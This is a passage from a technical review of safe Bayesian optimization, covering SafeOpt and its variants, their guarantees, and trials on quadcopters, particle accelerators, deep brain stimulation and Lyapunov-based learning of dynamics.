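Srinivas and colleagues derived their multiplier for GP-UCB, an algorithm that has no safe set and tries whichever candidate has the highest μ(x) + βσ(x). A candidate can rank high because the GP predicts a high value or because the GP has almost no data there. They proved that the average shortfall from the best score shrinks to zero, a guarantee that allows bad trials as long as they become rare. In the example, GP-UCB might jump to setting 4 early because nobody has measured anything near it. It would be lucky, since the true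 score there is 2.4, but a score of −1 would have fitted the same measurements equally well.

Sui and colleagues also tested an obvious fix, Safe-UCB, which applies the GP-UCB rule only to candidates that SafeOpt's test certifies. It is as cautious as SafeOpt, but it can get stuck. In round 2 of the example, the upper ends are 1.8, 2.0 and 1.5, so Safe-UCB tries setting 1 again. Further trials there lower its upper end toward the true score of 1.8, but never below it as long as the intervals are correct. Safe-UCB therefore never tries setting 2, so it never certifies setting 3. It ends with a score of 1.8, while SafeOpt reaches 2.4.

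Choosing the widest interval is a good way to avoid this trap, but it may not be the fastest way to find a maximum. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) introduced StageOpt, which first tries only expanders and then applies the GP-UCB rule inside the safe set it has built. They compared it with SafeOpt on 30 pairs of random functions, one for safety and one for performance, with ten starting points per pair and 100 trials per run. StageOpt expanded its safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. The split also avoids the need to compare interval widths for safety with those for performance, which is a problem for SafeOpt when the two have different units, such as degrees and newtons.

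### The best point within safe reach

SafeOpt cannot promise to find the highest score overall, and neither can any other algorithm that must stay safe under the same assumptions. Sui and colleagues therefore defined a target that such a learner can attain. Suppose that it can learn the scores in a set S to within an error ε. One step of reasoning with the Lipschitz constant then extends S to

R_ε(S) = S ∪ { x : f(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S }.

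Applying this reachability operator repeatedly to the seed set, until it adds no new points, gives the reachable set R̄_ε(S₀). The learner's target is the highest score in this set, written f*_ε.

The reachable set can leave out safe candidates. If setting 2 in the example scored 0.9 instead of 1.2, all five settings would still be safe, but even a learner with perfect measurements could not reach setting 3, since 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 from setting 2 and 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 from setting 1. The reachable set would be {0, 1, 2}, and the target would be the 1.8 at setting 1, although setting 4 scores 2.4. SafeOpt would repeat setting 2 until the upper end of its interval fell below 1. By then setting 2 would no longer be an expander, and the search would end once the upper end at setting 1 was also below 2.

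A finer grid can solve this problem. With an extra candidate at 2.5 that scores 1.2, SafeOpt could certify 2.5 from setting 2, setting 3 from 2.5, and setting 4 from setting 3. The learner would need more trials and computing time, because the number of grid points multiplies with each added parameter. Fifty values per parameter give 2,500 candidates for two parameters and 6.25 million for four. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues list this reliance on a discrete set of candidates among the main practical limits of SafeOpt and its variants.

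SafeOpt cannot reach a better region if unsafe settings completely separate it from the seed, whatever grid it uses. If the Lipschitz rule certifies x from x′, it also certifies every point on the straight line between them, because those points are closer to x′. So the rule cannot certify x from x′ if an unsafe setting lies on that line. *GoSafe* notes that separate safe regions occur even in linear control systems with adjustable parameters. A learner that starts in the wrong region will settle on the best policy there and have no sign that a better policy exists elsewhere.

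Measurement error also reduces the target. With the original scores and ε = 0.1, all five settings are reachable and the target is 2.4. With ε = 0.3, the step from setting 2 to setting 3 fails, because 1.2 − 0.3 − 1 is below zero, and the target drops to 1.8.

Later algorithms kept this framework. Tokmak and colleagues compute their band from sampled functions, but still use it to build a safe set, possible maximizers and expanders. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) replaces the Lipschitz constant with a bound on the RKHS norm, and again seeks only the best point within a subset of the candidates.

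### What Theorem 1 guarantees, and why

The theorem assumes that f has Lipschitz constant L and an RKHS norm of at most B, that the noise has mean zero and a known limit, and that every seed is safe. SafeOpt must use the multiplier of Srinivas and colleagues, although later proofs allow smaller ones. At any time the algorithm can recommend the candidate in S with the largest low(x), which need not be the one it tried last. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following hold:

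- every trial is safe, so f(xₜ) ≥ h for all t;
- from round t* onward, the recommended candidate scores at least f*_ε − ε.

Here t* is the smallest t that satisfies

t / (βₜ² γₜ) ≥ C (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε²,

where C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/λ), λ is the noise variance in the GP, and |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of candidates that a learner with perfect measurements could reach. For a finite set of candidates, βₜ²γₜ grows more slowly than t, so t* always exists, though it can run to millions of trials.

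A larger error ε weakens the guarantee by lowering the target and letting the learner finish further below it. In the example, the guaranteed final score is at least 2.4 − 0.1 = 2.3 when ε = 0.1, but only 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5 when ε = 0.3. SafeOpt itself does not use ε, so it may do better than either figure. The user can use ε as a stopping rule by ending the run when no interval in G or M is wider than ε.

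Sui and colleagues only outline the proof in the conference paper. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig write out every step and extend the result to several safety constraints. The argument uses probability only to ensure that the model is well calibrated. The rest is algebra that holds for any run in which the intervals contain the true scores.

Safety follows by induction. The seeds are safe by assumption. If x is in S and the rule certifies x′ from x, then f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ low(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

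To show that the learner makes progress, take a stretch of rounds in which S does not grow. The upper ends of the intervals can only fall and the lower ends can only rise, so G and M can lose members but not gain any. The widest interval among them therefore never gets wider. Each trial's interval has a width of at most 2βσ(x), and the information gain limits how large the values of σ² can be in total, so the squared widths add up to at most Cβ²γ. After n trials in the stretch, the width of the latest interval is the smallest so far, and so it is at most

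√(Cβ²γ / n).

Once n reaches Cβ²γ/ε², every interval in G and M is at most ε wide.

At that point S must grow if any point outside it is still reachable in one step. Suppose x is such a point, so that f(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S. Since high(x′) is at least f(x′), x′ passes the expander test, so its interval is at most ε wide. The lower end of that interval is at least f(x′) − ε, which is enough to certify x as safe under the Lipschitz rule.

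If the intervals are correct, S always stays within R̄₀(S₀), so it can grow only a limited number of times. This is why t* has the factor |R̄₀(S₀)|. The added 1 accounts for the final stretch, when S no longer grows. During this stretch, the best candidate in S always belongs to M, so its interval is also at most ε wide and the lower end is within ε of its true score. The recommended candidate's interval has a lower end at least as high, so its true score is within ε of the best true score in S.

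The count assumes the worst case, in which S grows by one candidate at a time and each addition takes a full stretch of trials. It also depends on the Lipschitz rule. If SafeOpt can also certify candidates by the GP's lower bound, the factor |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 becomes the number of all candidates. Without any Lipschitz constant, SafeOpt needs a different test for expanders. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues describe one that updates the GP as if a trial at x had returned exactly high(x), then checks whether any new candidate passes. According to *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, an earlier version that avoided the Lipschitz constant lost the guarantee about exploration. The paper's own proof restores that guarantee by using the norm bound.

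### The original experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt, Safe-UCB and GP-UCB on simulated functions and two sets of recorded data.

The simulation used 100 random functions drawn from a GP with a squared exponential kernel on a 50 × 50 grid. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB each ran for 100 rounds from each of 100 random safe starting points per function. On average, the best score SafeOpt had found so far was closer to the best reachable score than Safe-UCB's was, because Safe-UCB sometimes failed to explore poor settings at the edge of its safe set and got stuck. GP-UCB found scores above the best reachable score because it was not confined to the reachable set, but a number of its trials were unsafe. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely fell below the safety threshold.

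The functions were drawn from the same GP that the algorithms used as their model, which is close to an ideal case. Even so, the test does not confirm the theorem's safety guarantee. Sui and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant from the slopes of several random functions, which does not guarantee an upper bound. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues add that the paper does not report its exact settings, and they infer from its descriptions that it used a rule of thumb for β. The experiment is better evidence that the selection rule works, because SafeOpt and Safe-UCB certified candidates in the same way and differed only in which ones they tried.

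The second test used film ratings from the MovieLens website. According to GroupLens' *ml 100k README*, the data contain 100,000 ratings, from 1 to 5, that 943 users gave to 1,682 films in 1997 and 1998. Sui and colleagues described each film and each user by 20 numbers, computed from the ratings of a training group. To predict a rating, they multiplied each of the film's numbers by the user's corresponding number and added the results. This makes a new user's ratings a GP with a linear kernel. They set the safety threshold at the mean of all ratings, so a film could count as unsafe for being only slightly worse than average.

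For one user, the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all rated above the threshold. Safe-UCB's first four choices were also safe. GP-UCB moved further from the seed, and its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below the threshold.

Over 300 rounds, GP-UCB made its first unsafe recommendation much sooner than SafeOpt or Safe-UCB. When Sui and colleagues let the algorithms continue after a violation, GP-UCB covered nearly the whole reachable set, but its average rating was lower. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely made unsafe recommendations, and SafeOpt explored slightly more films than Safe-UCB. The test is a weak measure of how well the algorithms find the best film, because ratings take only five values and all three soon found a top-rated one.

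The third test used data from rats with spinal cord injuries. Electrodes on the spinal cord stimulated the nerves, and sensors recorded how strongly the leg muscles responded. *Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2012) used the same kind of data, and its score was the height of the electrical signal from one calf muscle. Each candidate is a pair of electrode positions, given by four coordinates. Sui and colleagues had 351 recorded stimulations of 126 configurations. They required the muscle response to stay above a threshold, because bad configurations are often painful and can set back rehabilitation. As in the film test, GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set and had higher average responses.

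In both the film test and the rat test, the algorithms chose from a list and the computer looked up what a viewer or a rat had done earlier, instead of running a new trial. For the films, the algorithms could choose only those that the user had already rated, since RecSysWiki's *MovieLens 100k Details* reports that about 94% of user-film pairs have no rating. Replaying records is a harmless way to compare selection rules on real, irregular data, but it cannot show how a patient would react to an untried configuration, or whether one stimulation changes the response to the next. The rat test also gave the algorithms an advantage that they would not have in a real first run, because Sui and colleagues fitted the kernel, including its length scales, to data from the 351 stimulations. A safe learner has to choose its kernel before it has seen most of the outcomes.

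### What a single score leaves out

SafeOpt treats a policy as a point x with a score f(x), which a formula calculates from the recorded trial. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that this approach does not require knowing the control law. An engineer can therefore use it to tune a manufacturer's proprietary controller.

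SafeOpt discards most of the information in a trial by reducing it to one number. If the quadcopter records its state a hundred times a second, a 30-second flight yields 3,000 states, but SafeOpt keeps only the smallest distance from the walls. Two policies can both score 0.7 meters even if they behave differently. One might pass close to a wall briefly at the start and then settle, while the other swings a little wider every second. The second policy might hit a wall after a minute, but its certificate covers only flights of the length tested.

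The certificate also holds only for the starting state that the trials share. A policy that is safe from the middle of the room may be unsafe from a point near the wall. *GoSafe* adds the starting state as an input, so its safe set consists of pairs of policies and starting states.

SafeOpt also cannot intervene during a trial, so any policy it chooses must be safe from start to finish. *GoSafe* monitors the state during the trial and switches to a backup policy before the machine leaves the region from which the backup is known to work. It can therefore try policies that it has not certified, and find safe regions that are not connected to the seed. This requires a machine that can measure its state and change controllers quickly. Someone who stimulates nerves or injects a drug may have no comparable way to undo a bad choice.

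Finally, f must stay the same throughout the run. A motor that wears out or a battery that runs down changes the score of every setting, including those the learner certified earlier, and SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe set. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own algorithm, which they used to choose spinal stimulation for a paralyzed patient. They had to assume that the patient's response did not improve over time, although the therapy is meant to improve it.

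## SafeOpt on robots, machines and patients

The original SafeOpt needs a Lipschitz constant, which engineers rarely know, and uses one score for both performance and safety. The first team to run it on a robot dropped the Lipschitz constant and then the single score.

### Thirty flights without a Lipschitz constant

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a commercial quadcopter. They certified a setting as safe whenever μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h and used no Lipschitz rule. The learner recomputes the safe set from the current GP in every round, so a poor flight can remove settings from it. The starting controller must also pass this test, whereas the original algorithm always keeps its seeds certified. The threshold h therefore had to be lower than the starting controller's performance. If the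 two were equal, any uncertainty would push the lower bounds of neighboring settings below h, and the safe set could not grow.

Without a Lipschitz constant, the learner has to test for expanders by updating the GP with an imagined high score. Doing this for every safe setting is slow, so the program checks settings from the widest interval to the narrowest and stops at the first expander. It skips any setting whose interval is narrower than the widest one among the possible maximizers, because SafeOpt would not choose that setting.

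In each flight, the quadcopter had to move to a position one meter away and was scored over five seconds. SafeOpt tuned two gains, which set the responses to position error and velocity. The resulting output went to the manufacturer's onboard controller, whose workings the team did not know. The score penalized position error, speed, tilt, rotation and control effort. It also served as the safety score, because the team reasoned that an unstable controller would score badly if the flight lasted long enough.

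The candidates were 10,000 pairs of gains between −0.6 and 0.1, including positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. The starting controller, with both gains at −0.4, was stable but performed poorly, and lowering the gains further made the quadcopter unstable. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer, which uses a GP to choose trials but has no safe set, would have started with both gains at 0.1 and lost control. SafeOpt kept its first three flights close to the starting gains, then sampled the safe region more widely, and finally concentrated on the best area. None of the 30 flights fell below the threshold. The best controller moved to the new position quickly and smoothly. Berkenkamp and colleagues show the improvement as flight paths rather than as a single number.

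The flight experiments used a fixed multiplier of β = 2, so the 30 safe flights are a good record, but no proof guaranteed their safety. Some of the caution came from the kernel, whose length scale was 0.05 for each gain over a range 0.7 wide. Data from one flight could therefore be used to certify only nearby settings.

### Separate models for performance and safety

A controller can score well overall despite a brief violent movement, so in 2016 Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to evaluate safety separately from performance.

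The extension gives performance f and each safety constraint gᵢ a separate GP. With each threshold subtracted from its score, the task becomes

maximize f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i.

One flight yields a measurement of every function. A setting is in the safe set only if it passes for all constraints:

μᵢ(x) − βσᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i.

Suppose the quadcopter must stay at least half a meter from the walls and never tilt beyond 30 degrees. If the GPs predict a distance of at least 0.6 meters for some setting but a tilt of up to 33 degrees, the learner is not allowed to fly it, however well it is likely to perform. The possible maximizers now depend on the interval for f, while the expanders depend on the intervals for the constraints. From these, SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest interval for any of the functions, so it can fly a setting whose performance is already well known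 to learn more about its tilt.

The safety proof needs all the confidence bands to be correct at once, which requires only modestly wider bands. In the earlier example with one flight, B = 2 and δ = 0.01, the proven multiplier was 5.7. If 224 constraints have the same norm bound and noise level and split δ equally, the multiplier rises only to 7.0. A larger practical drawback is that every extra constraint can exclude settings that all the others allow.

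In the journal version, Berkenkamp and colleagues also use context variables to transfer knowledge safely to new tasks. A context is an input to the GP that the learner does not choose, such as a quadcopter's required speed. Measurements at one speed then inform the predictions for another. The 2016 experiments, like the first flights, used a fixed β of 2, although the paper's theorem assumes a larger value.

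### Particle accelerators

A grid of candidates is manageable for two gains but not for dozens of magnets. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) avoids the grid by searching along one line at a time. Its method, LineBO, draws a line through the best setting found so far, runs SafeOpt on that line, and then picks a new direction from the new best setting. It fits a single GP to the data from all the lines. However, LineBO may miss settings that SafeOpt would reach on a full grid. If the safe region is shaped like a U, for example, a straight line from one arm to the other crosses unsafe settings.

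Researchers tested LineBO on SwissFEL, a Swiss laser that produces X-ray pulses from a beam of fast electrons. Experts selected between 5 and 40 parameters to tune, including magnet currents and beam positions. After 600 steps, which took about 15 minutes, the safe version of LineBO had reached a higher pulse energy than the previous expert setting without violating its safety constraint. The monitors that detect lost electrons were unavailable, so this constraint was mainly a minimum pulse energy, which matters to the scientists using the beam. A violation would have disturbed an experiment rather than damaged the laser. The main text gives no value for β, so the run is evidence that the method works in practice, but not a test of its safety guarantee.

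*Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial on HIPA, a proton accelerator with a beam power of 1.3 megawatts. Stray protons can damage the machine, so any of 224 signals, mostly from loss monitors and from current and temperature sensors, can trigger an automatic shutdown. The learner had to reduce the total losses without triggering a shutdown. Kirschner and colleagues scaled each signal so that −1 meant no loss and 0 meant its limit, or its lower warning level if it had one.

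They fixed β at 1, well below any proven value, and partly compensated with a margin of 0.1. Safe values are negative here, so a setting was certified if μ(x) + σ(x) ≤ −0.1 for every signal. If σ is 0.3, a setting that barely passes has a mean of −0.4 and, under the GP, about a 9% chance of exceeding the limit on that signal. If σ is 0.1, the chance is about 2%. The shutdown system's protection did not depend on the GP.

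The first HIPA experiment tuned five magnets at low beam intensity, starting from settings the team had deliberately made worse. Two methods without safety constraints, the standard Nelder–Mead search and an unsafe version of LineBO, shut the beam down at steps 12 and 19. The safe versions caused no shutdown and reduced the losses as far as CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary search. CMA-ES also avoided a shutdown but exceeded a warning level.

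At full production intensity, with 16 magnets, one safe version that changed a single magnet at a time caused a beam shutdown after 110 steps. Another, which followed the estimated direction of steepest improvement, completed two runs without a shutdown. CMA-ES caused a shutdown after 50 steps.

Kirschner and colleagues suspect that their model contributed to the safe version's failure. For this experiment, they replaced the 224 constraints with a single one, the largest of all the signals, and used no margin. The largest of several smooth functions has a kink wherever a different signal becomes the largest, and a GP with a smooth kernel can predict badly there. Noise in a signal close to its limit could also have caused the shutdown. Kirschner and colleagues recommend a larger margin and shorter length scales. The low-intensity experiment did use a margin, but losses at low intensity are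 further from their limits, so its clean record does not show that the corrected method would be safe at full power.

Limiting each step to 10% of the allowed range also helped, partly for reasons unrelated to the GP. The feedback systems that keep the proton beam stable need time to settle after a large change. A version without the limit took about one and a half times as long to finish. In another SwissFEL test, with 16 loss monitors now available, no losses occurred. This is reassuring but barely tests the safety rule, because the learner never had to turn back from a dangerous setting.

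Engineers at both accelerators could also inspect the model. The program plotted the predicted safe interval along each line, and an expert who found it too wide could shorten the length scale before the next trial. This uses knowledge that isn't in the GP, but the run's safety then depends partly on the expert's judgment.

### Brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation reduces tremor by sending current through electrodes implanted in the brain. Too much current can cause tingling, muscle contractions and other side effects, and patients differ in how much they tolerate. In *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* (2022), Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues used an algorithm to choose the settings for 15 patients with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor. For ten of them, a clinician first set the maximum voltage. In a second phase with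 seven patients, including two of those ten, safe Bayesian optimization also had to find the limits.

The algorithm chose one of four electrode contacts and a voltage, in steps of 0.2 V up to 5 V. A smartwatch measured the tremor, and the patient rated side effects from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The safety constraint was a rating below 3, so mild and moderate side effects worsened the performance score but did not count as violations. A separate GP modeled the side effects for each contact. The safe starting point was 1 V at every contact.

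Like the quadcopter team, Sarikhani and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant. This makes the safe set expand more aggressively, so they added other limits. When testing single contacts, the algorithm could raise the voltage by at most 1 V if the patient had felt no side effects at that contact, by at most 0.5 V after a mild side effect, and not at all after a moderate or severe one. The researchers could also switch the stimulation off quickly.

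The seven patients tried an average of 17.7 settings each. An earlier grid search needed 25.2, but with different patients. The best automatic settings reduced tremor about as much as the settings clinicians had found earlier. Three patients preferred the automatic setting, one preferred the clinical setting and three had no preference. Both the patient and the examiner knew which setting was on during the final comparison.

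Sarikhani and colleagues conclude that the procedure was safe. Their description of the method gives no value for β, but even a proven multiplier would not have guaranteed safety, because the proofs assume that the GP's starting mean is fixed in advance. Side effects increase with voltage, so they fitted a curve to each patient's reports and used it as the mean before the update. The hand-set limits on voltage jumps also make it impossible to say how much of the safety came from the GP.

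Tremor is a favorable case because its response to stimulation is large and easy to measure. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (2025) used simulations to study weaker effects, which are more typical of neurology and psychiatry. Standard Bayesian optimization performed poorly on them. The model was too uncertain at the edges of the range of settings, so the algorithm spent too many trials there. Testing those settings on a patient is risky because slightly too much current in the wrong location can cause a seizure.

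### Industrial controllers and current practice

Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, removed the grid in a different way from LineBO. They wrote the conditions for being safe, a possible maximizer or an expander as constraints in ordinary numerical optimization problems, and used a solver to search the continuous range for the widest interval. Because the solver would find no solution when no expander exists, they replaced the expander condition with a penalty and checked afterwards whether the result was an expander.

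On an industrial machine that positions parts to within less than a micrometer, their algorithm tracked 30% better than an earlier safe method. It also improved on the manufacturer's automatic tuning and needed about a seventh of the computation of a grid search. Safety again depends on the user's choice of β rather than on a multiplier calculated from a proof.

The trials with published details on safety differ widely in size and in what counted as a violation:

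| Trial | Parameters | Multiplier | Safety record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, first flights | 2 | fixed at 2 | no violation in 30 flights |
| SwissFEL, 2019 | up to 40 | not given in the main text | minimum pulse energy maintained |
| HIPA, low intensity | 5 | fixed at 1 | no shutdown by the safe versions |
| HIPA, full intensity | 16 | fixed at 1 | one shutdown in three safe runs |
| Brain stimulation | contact and voltage | not given in the methods | judged safe in seven patients |

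By September 2026, Bayesian optimization was an established way to tune controllers. Stenger and colleagues found 110 papers that used it on hardware, beginning with a walking robot in 2007, though not all of these papers tested safe exploration. Stenger and colleagues credit the quadcopter work with bringing safe Bayesian optimization to control and robotics. They distinguish safe optimization from ordinary constrained optimization, which may try unsafe settings as long as the final one is acceptable. Earlier reviews often overlooked or conflated such variants.

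The review also describes ways to use existing knowledge of a machine. An engineer can take the starting controller from a simulation. An engineer can also use a model to calculate how much error a controller can tolerate before it becomes unstable, and add that margin as a constraint. Either method can make the first trials safer if the model is accurate enough.

Stenger and colleagues call the lack of standard test problems a major gap and have begun a shared collection called TuneControl. Without standard problems, violation rates from different trials are hard to compare. For example, a quadcopter that starts far from any dangerous setting can complete 30 safe flights with a poor safety rule, while an accelerator running near 224 limits may shut down even with a better one.

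## Learned dynamics with stability guarantees

SafeOpt can tune a quadcopter's controller without a model of flight, but each certificate covers only one maneuver from one starting state. A learner that models the dynamics can certify a policy for a region of starting states and any length of time. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues did this by combining a GP with Lyapunov functions, a standard tool in control theory for proving that a system returns to its target.

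They write the dynamics as a known part plus an unknown error,

f(x, u) = p(x, u) + e(x, u),

where x is the state, u is the action and f(x, u) is the next state. The GP learns the error e. After each step, the learner subtracts p(x, u) from the next state it has measured, which gives a noisy measurement of e(x, u). Adding the GP's mean for e to p gives the predicted next state μ(x, u), with standard deviation σ(x, u). If the state has several components, σ is the sum of their standard deviations. The model must again be well calibrated, which here means that the true next state is within βσ(x, u) of μ(x, u).

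The theory assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. It allows noise in the measurements but not in the motion, so the guarantees don't cover a quadcopter in gusty wind.

### The region of attraction

Suppose a motor has to keep a pendulum upright and motionless, but is too weak to lift it back from a large angle. The region of attraction of a policy is the set of states from which the policy is sure to bring the pendulum back to this target state. Whether a state is in this region depends on velocity as well as angle. The motor may be able to recover from a lean of 10 degrees if the pendulum is at rest, but not if it is falling fast.

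Berkenkamp and colleagues define failure as leaving the region of attraction. Whether a state is safe therefore depends on the policy, and a better policy makes more states safe. The learner can collect data in those states to improve the policy further. A new policy must not shrink the region of attraction, and an exploratory action must not take the system out of it.

The learner starts with a policy that works in a small region around the target. An engineer can often design one from the known model p, because most models are accurate near the target and less accurate further away.

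### Lyapunov functions

Nobody can check whether a system returns to its target by simulating it forever. A Lyapunov function v replaces this with a check of single steps. It assigns a number to every state, zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the height of a point in a bowl. For a number c, the level set V(c) contains all states with v(x) ≤ c. If a policy π satisfies

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

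at every state in V(c) except the target, then V(c) is a region of attraction. The system cannot leave V(c), because v would have to rise above c. Inside V(c), v falls at every step, and because the dynamics are continuous, it cannot settle anywhere except at the target.

Suppose the state is a single number x with target 0, and v(x) = x². The level set V(1) is the interval from −1 to 1. A policy that always moves the system from x to 0.7x takes it from 1 to 0.7 and then to 0.49, so v falls from 1 to 0.49 and then to 0.24. v has to decrease throughout the level set. If v rose at x = 0.6, the learner could certify only level sets with c below 0.36, even if v fell at every state further out.

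A level set can enforce other constraints. If V(c) contains no state within half a meter of a wall, a quadcopter that starts in V(c) stays at least that far from the wall while it flies with the certified policy.

The theorems assume that the user supplies v. For a mechanical system, the energy in the known model is a good candidate.

### Checking the decrease on a grid

The learner does not know f, so it can only bound the value of v at the next state. If L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v, that value lies in the interval

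v(μ(x, u)) ± L_v βσ(x, u).

As in SafeOpt, the learner intersects this interval with the ones from earlier rounds. But v has to decrease, so the learner judges safety by the upper end, high(x, u).

It cannot test infinitely many states, so it tests a grid on which every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. Theorem 2 of Berkenkamp and colleagues sets the margin that makes this sufficient. If every grid point x in V(c) satisfies

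high(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δ τ, where L_Δ = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v,

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, v falls at every state in V(c) and V(c) is a region of attraction. L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy.

The margin accounts for how much v at the current and next states can change when the current state moves a distance τ from a grid point. The policy's action changes by at most L_π τ, so state and action together change by at most (L_π + 1)τ. The next state then changes by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ, and v at the next state changes by at most L_v L_f (L_π + 1)τ. The value of v at the current state changes by at most L_v τ.

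In the example, the state x = 1 has a predicted next state of 0.7. If L_v = 2, L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.5, then L_Δ = 2 × 1 × 1.5 + 2 = 5. If β = 2 and σ = 0.05, the upper end of the interval is 0.49 + 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.69. With τ = 0.02, this bound has to be below 1 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.90, so the state passes.

| σ | τ | Upper bound on v at the next state | Must be below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.90 | passes |
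| 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.90 | fails |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.50 | fails |

More measurements would help in the second case, because they reduce σ. In the third case, the grid is so coarse that σ would have to fall below 0.0025, a twentieth of its present value. A finer grid would work better there, and it needs more computing time but no new data.

The check can reject states that are safe. With σ = 0.12, the next state lies between 0.46 and 0.94, where x² is at most about 0.88, so a sharper calculation would pass this state. The check rejects it because it uses the steepness of v at x = 1 everywhere. Berkenkamp and colleagues used local Lipschitz constants for v in their experiments, which lets the check accept some of these safe states without weakening the guarantee.

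### Why the check fails beside the target

At x = 0.3, v is 0.09, so the test requires high(x, u) to be below 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01, which no amount of data can achieve because v is never negative. Even if the learner knew for certain that every state x moves to 0.7x, the test would pass only beyond x = 0.44. With σ = 0.05, it passes only beyond x = 0.77. A grid with a quarter of the spacing would lower the 0.44 limit to 0.22, but no grid can lower it to zero, because v goes to zero at the target and the margin does not.

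The initial safe policy therefore has to cover the area around the target. In this example, it has to bring the system back from at least x = 0.77 before the learner can certify all of V(1). The idealized algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues sets the upper bounds for the initial policy's state-action pairs low enough in advance that they count as having passed. Right beside the target, such a bound would be negative, so it cannot be a true bound on v. This area counts as safe only because the algorithm assumes that the initial policy works there.

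Methods for known dynamics have the same difficulty. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) leave a small neighborhood of the target out of their check. They point out that this check can show, under further conditions, that the system stays near the target, but not that it converges to it.

### The learning loop

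Each round of the algorithm begins by improving the policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues adjust the policy's parameters step by step to reduce the predicted cost, with an added term that favors a larger guaranteed decrease in v. They do this because finding the policy with the largest certified level set, which would be ideal, is too hard to do exactly.

The learner then fixes the new policy and finds the largest c for which every grid point in V(c) passes the test. This check is needed because training encourages the decrease but does not guarantee it. If the policy is badly trained, the certified set is small but the certificate is still valid, and the learner can return to the previous policy.

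Next, the learner lists the state-action pairs it may try. The state must be in V(c), and the pair must satisfy high(x, u) ≤ c, so that the next state is also in V(c). An exploratory action may therefore raise v. In the example with c = 1, suppose x = 0.8 and σ = 0.05. If an action's predicted next state is 0.85, the upper bound is 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92, so the learner may try it, although v probably rises from 0.64 to 0.72. If the predicted next state is 0.93, the upper bound is 1.06, so the learner must not try the action.

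The learner picks the permitted state-action pair with the widest interval for v at the next state. It drives the system to that state, takes the action, measures the result and updates the GP. The update reduces the uncertainty, which allows more grid points to pass in the next round. The system is still in V(c) after the exploratory action, so the current policy can serve as the backup policy and bring it back to the target.

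### What Theorems 3 and 4 guarantee

Theorem 3 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified level set lies inside the current policy's true region of attraction in every round. It follows directly from Theorem 2 and needs only continuity and a well-calibrated model, which does not have to be a GP.

Theorem 4 adds a guarantee about exploration, and for this it needs a GP. The error e must have an RKHS norm of at most B, and the measurement noise must be sub-Gaussian with scale R. The multiplier is a more cautious version of Chowdhury and Gopalan's,

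β = B + 4R √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

The theorem also assumes a finite list of exploratory actions and an idealized algorithm that extends the safe set with Lipschitz constants, as SafeOpt does. With probability at least 1 − δ, three things then hold together:

- the certified level set is always inside the true region of attraction;
- every permitted exploratory action leads to a state in that region;
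- after n* measurements, the learner has certified at least as many state-action pairs as a comparison learner that knows v at the next state to within ε for every pair it can safely visit.

The comparison learner also knows the Lipschitz constants and always finds the best policy. It resembles the reachable set in SafeOpt's theorem, and so does the formula for n*, which is the smallest n that satisfies

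n / (β²γ) ≥ C q L_v² (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε².

Here q is the number of state components, C depends on the noise as before, and |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of pairs that the comparison learner could certify with perfect measurements. The printed theorem has L_v² in the denominator, but the proof has it in the numerator. The proof's version makes sense because a steeper v gives wider intervals, which take more measurements to shrink.

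For 10,000 grid states, 20 actions, two state components, L_v = 2, ε = 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.01, n* would be about 280 million even if β²γ were only 1. This assumes that every state-action pair is reachable and, like SafeOpt's bound, is a worst-case figure, so it doesn't indicate how long exploration takes in practice.

### The simulated pendulum

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version of the algorithm on a simulated pendulum with limited torque, whose state consists of its angle and angular velocity. They gave the learner a linear model of the pendulum with too low a mass and no friction. The initial safe policy was the best policy for this model. It applied too little torque, so it performed poorly and could recover the simulated pendulum only from a small region.

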